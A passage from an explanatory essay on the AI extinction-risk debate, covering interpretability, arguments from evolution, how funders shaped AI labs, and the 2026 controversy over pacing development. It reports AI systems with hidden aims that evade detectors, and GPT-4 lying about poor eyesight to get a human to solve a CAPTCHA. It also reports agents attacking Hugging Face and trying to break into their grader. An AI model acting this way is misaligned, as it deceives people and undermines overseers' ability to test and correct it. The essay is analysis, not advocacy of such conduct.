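He didn't think reading the matrices would be enough either. Developers who discovered that a system was planning murder would still not know how to build one that wasn't, and a less careful company might catch up while they worked. They might also be tempted to train the system until the alarm stopped. Suppose 10 of every 100 systems have a hidden aim, and a detector catches 8 of the 10 and never raises a false alarm. If the developers throw away the 8, then 2 of the remaining 92 have a hidden aim, or about 2%. If they keep training the 8 instead,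 perhaps half will lose the aim and half will keep it in a form the detector misses. Then 6 of the 100 have a hidden aim, and the detector catches none of them.

Yudkowsky says that none of this makes alignment impossible. He suspects that it has simple solutions, which people could find in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but he doesn't think anyone is on course to find them in time. He compares them to an improvement in neural networks. For decades, most networks passed each unit's total through a fiddly curve called a sigmoid. Researchers later found that replacing negative totals with zero, as the staircase network does, works much better.

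### Amodei on opacity

Dario Amodei was one of Yudkowsky's friendly sceptics in 2013. By 2025 he ran Anthropic, which sells language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he called people's ignorance of how these systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and traced many problems to that ignorance. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour that they can't predict. They can find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, only by trying them. Banks can't use a model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

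The essay doesn't mention the 2013 conversation, but comparing the two suggests what changed. In 2013 Amodei was mostly discussing an opaque part inside a larger machine, and he thought people could catch a suspicious component by questioning the AI. In a language model the whole system is opaque, including whatever chooses its actions, and that was the kind of opacity that had worried Yudkowsky. Amodei had also lost confidence in questioning the AI. He compared it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is "very obviously unreliable."

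He had not adopted Yudkowsky's conclusions. He described the case for deceitful, power-seeking AI as a set of vague theoretical arguments, and said he could sympathise both with people who found them compelling and with people who found them laughable. He thought the debate was stuck because models were opaque, so nobody could catch one in the middle of a deceitful thought. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan.

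His dates are less comforting than his tone, because he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the scan took the full five to ten years, it would come three to nine years after that AI. He recommended restricting chip exports to China, partly to gain a year or two for interpretability, but that would not close the gap. Meeting Anthropic's own target of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027 would have closed it.

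"Unprecedented" is probably too strong. A commenter under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* puts trained networks in the same class as plant varieties and most medicines, which people make and use without being able to say readily why they behave as they do. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), where he points out that someone who has watered and weeded a tomato plant can still wonder how it works. The two are not entirely independent, since Amodei thanks Wattenberg for comments on the essay. But the shared comparison suggests that this part of the rationalists' case had become fairly ordinary by 2025.

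### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares built their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, on the same observation. Its second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* explain that AIs are code running on computers, but that they differ from handcrafted software and violate many assumptions people make about inventions. Engineers understand the training procedure but not what it produces.

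The book's website answers the question "Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?" with "No", but in the same chapter's list of questions it answers "Probably" to whether intelligence is understandable in principle. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. According to the book's website, researchers who work on the problem at the leading companies flatly rejected this.

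A later chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", turns from why these networks are opaque to why they could be dangerous. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so it keeps any internal mechanisms that produce good ones. A system trained to be helpful could therefore act helpfully during training while having quite different aims, then act very differently when it has new options.

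The book's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet it produced people who use condoms. The book also imagines aliens who study early humans and correctly predict that we will crave sugar, fat and salt. They wouldn't predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes would fit their theory at least as well.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky added that human behaviour served reproduction well enough for most of our history, until a burst of technology, including contraception, broke the connection. Soares calls the equivalent moment in AI the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Yudkowsky argues, as he did in 2013, that this happens because the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals.

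### What evolution is evidence for

Pope thinks we can't infer from human history whether this will happen to AI. He attributes our sudden rise to culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Animals lose nearly all of this learning when they die. Humans pass some of it on, and even if only 1 part in 10,000 survives, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by saving learning that is now lost, because they already use most of their computing power to train a single large model.

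He also denies that people were trained in one environment and then deployed in another. Evolution shaped the brain's learning machinery, but each person then learns from scratch in the world they are born into. A modern person and a hunter-gatherer are therefore separate training runs, so it isn't surprising that they turn out differently. Pope compares drawing lessons for AI from evolution to worrying that your car will explode because another company's cars did, when that company used landmines as hubcaps.

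This is a strong objection to the claim about timing, because that claim rests on a single case that has a good explanation of its own. (Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast, for example by doing AI research, but he expects people to be able to experiment and correct mistakes as it does.) The objection is weaker against the claim that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. People are an example, whatever the mechanism, but one example shows only that this can happen.

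*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests breeding as a closer comparison, since breeders, like developers, choose the traits they want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the present range of human behaviour, and that the method might fail only far beyond that range. His view is much more hopeful than the book's, though breeding can also go wrong, as it did with the cannibal flour beetles.

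*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, by the book's authors, accepts that training and evolution differ. It argues that human love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that training lacks, such as having to cooperate and find mates in bands of hunter-gatherers, so we shouldn't expect AI to develop these feelings the same way. That is reasonable, but if such details decided whether humans became kind, details of this kind could also have decided how humans came to ignore their genes, as Pope says.

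### What developers can do without understanding

Nora Belrose and Pope see developers' access to a model's weights as a reason for optimism. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes much of their case in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope argue that most children grow up reasonably decent even though parents can shape them only from outside, by example, reward and punishment. Developers can adjust every weight directly, control everything a model sees, and repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the model's memory each time so that it can't adapt to them.

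Belrose and Pope therefore call neural networks "white boxes", while MIRI calls them black boxes. Byrnes lists two facts that he thinks everyone can accept. First, a satisfying explanation of why a language model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aircraft designers can usually explain why their plane pitches to the left. Second, you can see and change every number in a language model, and nobody has that kind of access to even a mouse's brain.

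Pope says his point has almost nothing to do with explaining the network. The staircase example supports this, since the training program could correct a weight without any explanation of what the network did. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a short reply, accepts that having the weights is a reason for hope but says there is a huge gap between having them and understanding them.

The two sides disagree most about whether training would remove a fault that doesn't show in the output. Belrose and Pope think training would dismantle a secret murder plot, because the network could use the same circuitry to do its job better. Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He suspects this is because brains edit desires by a cruder method than the one used on language models, so his objection applies mainly to future AI that learns as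 brains do, which is the kind he expects. Belrose replied that her arguments don't depend on AI resembling a language model.

Her side has the stronger argument about any fault that makes a model worse at its training task. But training would do very little to remove a plot that barely affected the network's performance on that task, so developers would have to find it some other way.

### Knowing what people value

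In a parable by Yudkowsky, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building, but you also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things you didn't think to mention.

Unlike this genie, GPT-4 generally does what people mean, and it usually answers sensibly when people ask whether an outcome would be good or bad. Barnett argues that MIRI should therefore have become more hopeful. By his reading, MIRI thought two things would be hard: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about that function. He thinks GPT-4 has come close to solving the first problem, but he does not claim that anyone has solved the second. He also says repeatedly that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human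 values.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The difficulty, he said, was getting human values into its preferences. Another defender of MIRI's position compared giving an AI access to GPT-4's moral advice to letting it phone a stranger. The advice may be excellent, but the AI must still be motivated to follow it.

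The record partly supports each side. Yudkowsky told Hibbard much the same thing in 2006, and the 2017 agenda says it isn't enough for a system to work out what its makers intended. MIRI therefore didn't invent the distinction to explain away GPT-4. But Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and in his 2017 talk he listed designing a good way to learn values among the most critical work. Training on human text has solved much of that problem for everyday purposes.

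Barnett's best evidence is that GPT-4 both describes what people want and acts on it. MIRI's distinction is hard to test on such a system, because a model that held human values and one that only knew them might give the same answers. One person who shares MIRI's view did propose a test, saying he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that resisted jailbreaks without separate filters on their inputs and outputs. Jailbreaks are relevant because a model that drops its principles when a request is cleverly phrased doesn't seem to hold them firmly.

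### How the early predictions did

Yudkowsky was right that people would use AI they couldn't interpret. He was thinking of careless researchers, but worried ones, including Amodei, did so too.

He was wrong about which algorithms they would use. In 2013 he said that neural networks had lost. He also expected language to come late, and in 2010 he applauded another commenter's line that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee that AI would handle language at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. This was a serious mistake, because an AI that understands instructions long before it becomes dangerous gives people time to use it for safety work.

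The parable of the literal-minded genie also held up poorly. Barnett recalls that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and language models don't usually treat instructions that way. MIRI can say that the parable was about superintelligence, but it was reasonable for readers to think it described AI in general.

The evidence on whether AI minds are alien is mixed. In 2022 Yudkowsky still held that AI was "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and that very little inside GPT-3 would translate into human thinking. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that systems trained on human writing will occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, as humans do. Anthropic has found millions of recognisable concepts inside one of its models, which favours Pope's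 view. But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and the ones people recognise first are likely to be the least alien.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to begin deceiving its programmers when it reached superintelligence. Amodei reports many experiments in which far weaker models lied or deceived under somewhat artificial training. These results make the danger look more real, but they also let researchers study it while mistakes are still survivable. They don't strictly refute Yudkowsky, who had allowed that people might deliberately produce such problems early.

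His central prediction, that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, is too vague to test. He didn't say how capable a system must be before this happens, so he can count a language model's bad behaviour as support and dismiss good behaviour by saying the model is still too weak. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision. The prediction would be more useful if it specified a level of ability and a level of supervision, because it could then turn out to be wrong.

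## How did these ideas reach the companies and governments?

The ideas spread mainly through a few rich readers and the researchers they paid or introduced to one another. Some who took the warnings most seriously then decided to build the technology themselves, before somebody less careful did. That reasoning, which is close to the plan Yudkowsky drew up in 1999 and later renounced, helped lead to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

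### Donors and DeepMind

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, began giving to the Singularity Institute in the mid-2000s. In 2006 he offered to match $100,000 of other people's donations, and he backed the first Singularity Summit, a public conference the Institute helped run at Stanford that May. His gifts totaled more than $1 million over the next decade. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him, and became another regular donor. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2025 letter on superintelligence.

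The Summit connected AI researchers with investors. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on his 2008 essay, finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence that year, and the Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize. In August 2010, he and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, spoke at the Summit in San Francisco. They wanted backers for an AI company, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party. Thiel's firm invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind, which Hassabis and Legg founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. Tallinn also invested. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

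### Bostrom's book and OpenAI

Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave the subject an academic home. His book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who then ran research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

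In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together academics, company researchers and people who worked on existential risk in Puerto Rico. They produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which was mild enough for thousands of AI researchers to sign. Musk gave the Institute $10 million for such research. That July it granted about $7 million to 37 projects, with about $1.2 million in additional funding from Open Philanthropy.

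Musk also worried about Google, which now owned DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to him that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." In December 2015 they announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Thiel. (Altman's email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.) Scott Alexander objected at the time that sharing powerful AI openly would help careless people as much as careful ones.

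### Grants and Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky started out as a critic, explaining at length in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. He later came to think the risk deserved a great deal of money. Open Philanthropy, which he ran and which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded, became the largest funder of AI safety work. It eventually gave MIRI more than $14 million. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

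When Open Philanthropy announced that grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also advising Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Amodei said in a 2017 podcast interview that OpenAI's technical safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He also hoped that rival organisations would cooperate once they saw how powerful AI was (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). In 2017 he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. According to Hedley's account in the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept bringing up how the company could raise more money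 and win.

Amodei, his sister and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader and prominent effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud, supplied most of a $580 million round.

Amodei's reason for starting another AI company was that a careful one could lead the others to be more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such calls, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

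Influence through board seats worked less well. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, fired Altman for not being candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

### The premises at work

The AI companies now employ people to deal with both premises. Interpretability teams work on the second. Chris Olah, who did much to create interpretability research, led such a team at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. DeepMind also has an interpretability team.

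Tests for dangerous abilities address the first premise. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire money and computers, and avoid being shut down. These abilities roughly match the drives Omohundro had listed. GPT-4 did not succeed at these tasks, although it wrote messages asking a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots and falsely claiming to have poor eyesight. The testing group later became METR, an independent evaluator. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of ability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year.

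Such tests let developers put off the question of a model's aims, because a model that cannot make a biological weapon will not make one, whatever its aims. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, or can fail the test on purpose, the tests no longer offer this reassurance, and developers have to rely on the interpretability teams.

### The 2023 statement and the governments

The one-sentence statement that CAIS published in May 2023 mattered largely because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The heads of three leading AI companies had told governments that their industry's product might contribute to human extinction. CAIS, too, had received millions from Open Philanthropy.

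Britain was the first to act. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the three men that same month, and in November he hosted a summit of 28 countries at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes. The governments agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up an institute to test these models. The United States then set up its own and appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025.

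### Did the warnings start the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the introduction to Thiel did happen.

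People inside the movement make the same charge more seriously. In a comment on Akash's Effective Altruism Forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one person wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." In the essay *What just happened?*, another insider complains that the community hardly criticised the companies until recently, and blames an unwillingness to challenge power and a habit of accepting arguments about good consequences without calling out people who misused them.

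In 2012, Hinton and two students in Toronto beat every rival at labelling photographs, which persuaded the industry to invest in deep learning. Google bought their company the next year, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of network that most language models use. None of this depended on LessWrong, and companies that could make money from such systems would surely have competed to build them anyway, so it is too strong to say that LessWrong created the race.

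But the movement probably made the race start sooner, and it helped determine who competed. In his email, Altman gave fear of Google as a reason to found OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders contributed to the founding of Anthropic. A careful person who is warned that careless people are about to build something dangerous may stay away, or may hurry to build it first. Vinge had noticed in 1993 that competition would make AI hard to stop, and the founders added the idea that they were the right people to win that competition.

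### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. In seven posts on X, Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." He said that senior people expressed more fear in private than they did to the press. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it very well but believed they had to do it themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He also raised the worry about opacity, asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

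Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 10%, though reports differ on whether he meant this decade or the next ten years.

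*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That weekend Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". This reason contains both of the rationalists' premises. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

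His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Those governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The November sequel proposed legislation that would also require risk assessments and audits, and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

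Amodei had not always wanted to slow down. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the danger. He compares studying the danger with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He still rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would carry on, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who thinks AI might well kill everyone, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

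The backlash came quickly. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that the White House shared a Pentagon post asking for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". But the administration was not consistent. Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

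### Is the fear an industry story?

Critics on the left complained instead that these fears serve the AI industry. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the threat of extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". He argues that the companies have exploited old tales about thinking machines and a myth of "super-smart men", and that politicians and journalists lack the means to challenge them. When Hinton told a BBC presenter that a risk above 10% was not unreasonable, she could only say "Wow." James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, had argued in the *Noema* essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* that prophecies of superintelligence make the people building it look like the only ones fit to manage it, and draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

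This account of where the fear came from is wrong. Ball mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, which is older than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Good was writing about extermination by machines in 1959. Ball's point about expertise is stronger. Someone who knows how to train a language model does not necessarily know how likely it is to end the human race, but journalists often treat the first kind of knowledge as proof of the second.

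Alexander replied to such critics in October. He distinguished three supposed motives: to advertise the product by making it sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, and to win regulation that shuts out smaller competitors (regulatory capture). He called all three clearly false. He argued that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies.

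The first of these arguments is fairly strong. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, by Katja Grace and colleagues. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also points to people who gave up money to speak out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander mistakenly says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander reports a sentence earlier.

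His evidence about Amodei is weaker than he makes it sound. He relies first on the 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, when Amodei had no AI company to promote. Amodei did talk about "potentially world-ending AIs" and accepted that an AI could in principle care only about paperclips. But he spent most of the conversation doubting Yudkowsky's version of the danger. MIRI's (2014) published summary, which all the participants approved, lists him among those who found the smiley-face example implausible and thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. In MIRI's transcript, he makes a point about Yudkowsky's logic by saying that Friendly AI "might deserve to be taken seriously or it might not", which is hardly a warning.

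Amodei's own account is more modest than Alexander's. In the November essay he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at Google. The paper was mostly about accidents with machines such as cleaning robots, and it said that these could be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios. By the 2017 interview he was worried about an arms race, but he was also working at OpenAI. So he was working on AI's risks about five years before he had a company of his own, but his alarm grew while he worked in the industry. That change is compatible with honest learning, but it does not fit the phrase "the exact same warnings".

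The evidence is better for two of the others. Legg wrote in his 2008 thesis, two years before DeepMind was founded, that if anything ever approached absolute power, a superintelligent machine would come close. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." By May he was using the danger as a reason to create OpenAI, which was founded that December.

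The fear predates their products, so these men did not invent it to sell them, though they could believe it sincerely and still benefit from it. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns go back decades and so are not a publicity stunt, but he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products (openparliament.ca).

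Dave Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, makes an objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that applies even if Amodei is sincere. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and by the end of its first day of trading in November it was worth about $1.75 trillion. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all.

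Amodei's essay partly supports this objection, because he says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down together, the company in front stays in front. The plan may still be a good one, since a safety measure can be both necessary and profitable. But Amodei's commercial interest makes his support poor evidence that the plan goes far enough, and is a good reason to let people without shares in Anthropic set the limits.

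### Who pays the critics

Much of the industry is funding the rebuttal to the fear of AI extinction, which would be odd if the fear were simply an industry story. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president. Johnston traces much of the September backlash to accounts linked to this fund, Andreessen Horowitz, two other groups that oppose regulation, and the White House.

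Tyler Johnston runs a group that monitors AI companies, so he isn't neutral. He collected more than 10,000 posts by keyword and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned, but that would also happen if thousands of people were independently annoyed. Because he chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, his figures can't be used to measure how much of the public's scepticism came from industry. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry.

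He also acknowledges that the other side has a lot of money. Besides Moskovitz and Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million on paper in 2021. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The AI industry is therefore financing both sides of the argument, and knowing who paid for a claim about extinction doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe it.

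### Should worried people work there?

Coxon's resignation also divided the rationalists. In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticised what he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the position that worried employees should quit, and that a worried company or country should stop building advanced AI even if its rivals carry on. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause, but he thinks a pause is unlikely and that people need a Plan C in case it doesn't happen. In Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment stay ahead and use their lead to make their AI safe before the others catch up. This is less likely to work if those companies lose their most worried staff.

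Vitalik Buterin, who had counted Alexander among his heroes since his teens, replied to him in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C amounts to the same argument as cruder calls for America to win the race, which is that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. In the 2010s Alexander had urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest argument, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force. Buterin points out that any group can tell itself it is the careful one. The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports him, since the founders of each new company thought they would be safer than the last.

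Alexander answered that he would never ask Ukraine to surrender merely because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Ben Pace thought these comparisons left out the danger that the better side creates. He imagined a Mexican militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, arrest the cartels, and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the militia.

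Whether a careful company should quit the race depends largely on how much safer it is than a careless one. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% with a global pause, 20% without one if a careful company leads, and 40% without one if a careless company leads. If the careful company stays in the race and the chance of a pause is 10%, the total risk is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%. Quitting would leave a careless company in the lead, so it lowers the total risk only if it raises the chance of a pause from 10% to more than 61%. But if racing leaves the careful company so little time that the risk under its lead is 35%, quitting is better as long as it raises the chance of a pause above 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger can give a worried employee opposite advice.

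In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, forum member CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it matters. That would be very little time to solve a problem that MIRI worked on for two decades. CA23 does grant that the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy.

Others think a company has options besides stopping for good and racing on. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI institute, proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if nobody follows. He thinks Alexander attacked a weaker proposal than his. He also thinks it may be easier to get a company to simply pause than to get it to promise a pause that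 depends on ambiguous signs of what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic has tried something small along these lines. In November Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

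## Are AI systems becoming smarter than humans?

A six-week delay matters much more if machines are about to become smarter than people than if they are decades away from it. To judge how close they are, we need to define "smarter". Pocket calculators have been better than people at long division since the 1970s, but nobody thinks they are smarter than people.

### Putting a number on intelligence

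Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as the power to steer the future towards a target, whatever route that takes. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he suggested a way to measure it. Rank every possible outcome by how much the system wants it, then count the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved. If there are *N* possible outcomes and *n* of them are at least that good, the system's power in bits is

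log₂(*N* / *n*).

A system that achieves the single best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. In another essay that year, Yudkowsky added that an intelligent system must do this in many different fields and without using vast resources. Otherwise, a machine that opens locks by trying every combination would count as intelligent. It is easy to count the possible outcomes for a lock, but nobody can do so for a company or a war, so the definition is more useful for explaining what Yudkowsky fears than for measuring an actual machine.

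Shane Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, tried to cover every field at once. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they imagined putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate, and adding up how well it does:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The Σ means we add up the weighted rewards for all environments.

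Suppose there were only three environments, with *K* equal to 1, 2 and 3:

| | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Agent C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

Agent C has the highest total score without being the best at anything. But if the weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A would score 0.7 and C would score 0.6. The real weights depend on which programming language you use to measure program length. Nobody can calculate the full total, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment.

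An agent that beats another in every environment scores higher overall, however the environments are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence nearly requires this, since it covers practically every field. When a machine is far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, whether it is "smarter" depends on which fields you care about.

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such high scores may show only how much a system has practised, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training examples. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that standard, people are still far ahead at learning language, since a teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words and a large model has read trillions.

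Chollet also designed puzzles to test this. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on these puzzles using an enormous amount of computing, and Chollet's group released a harder set a few months later.

### Pinker and Alexander

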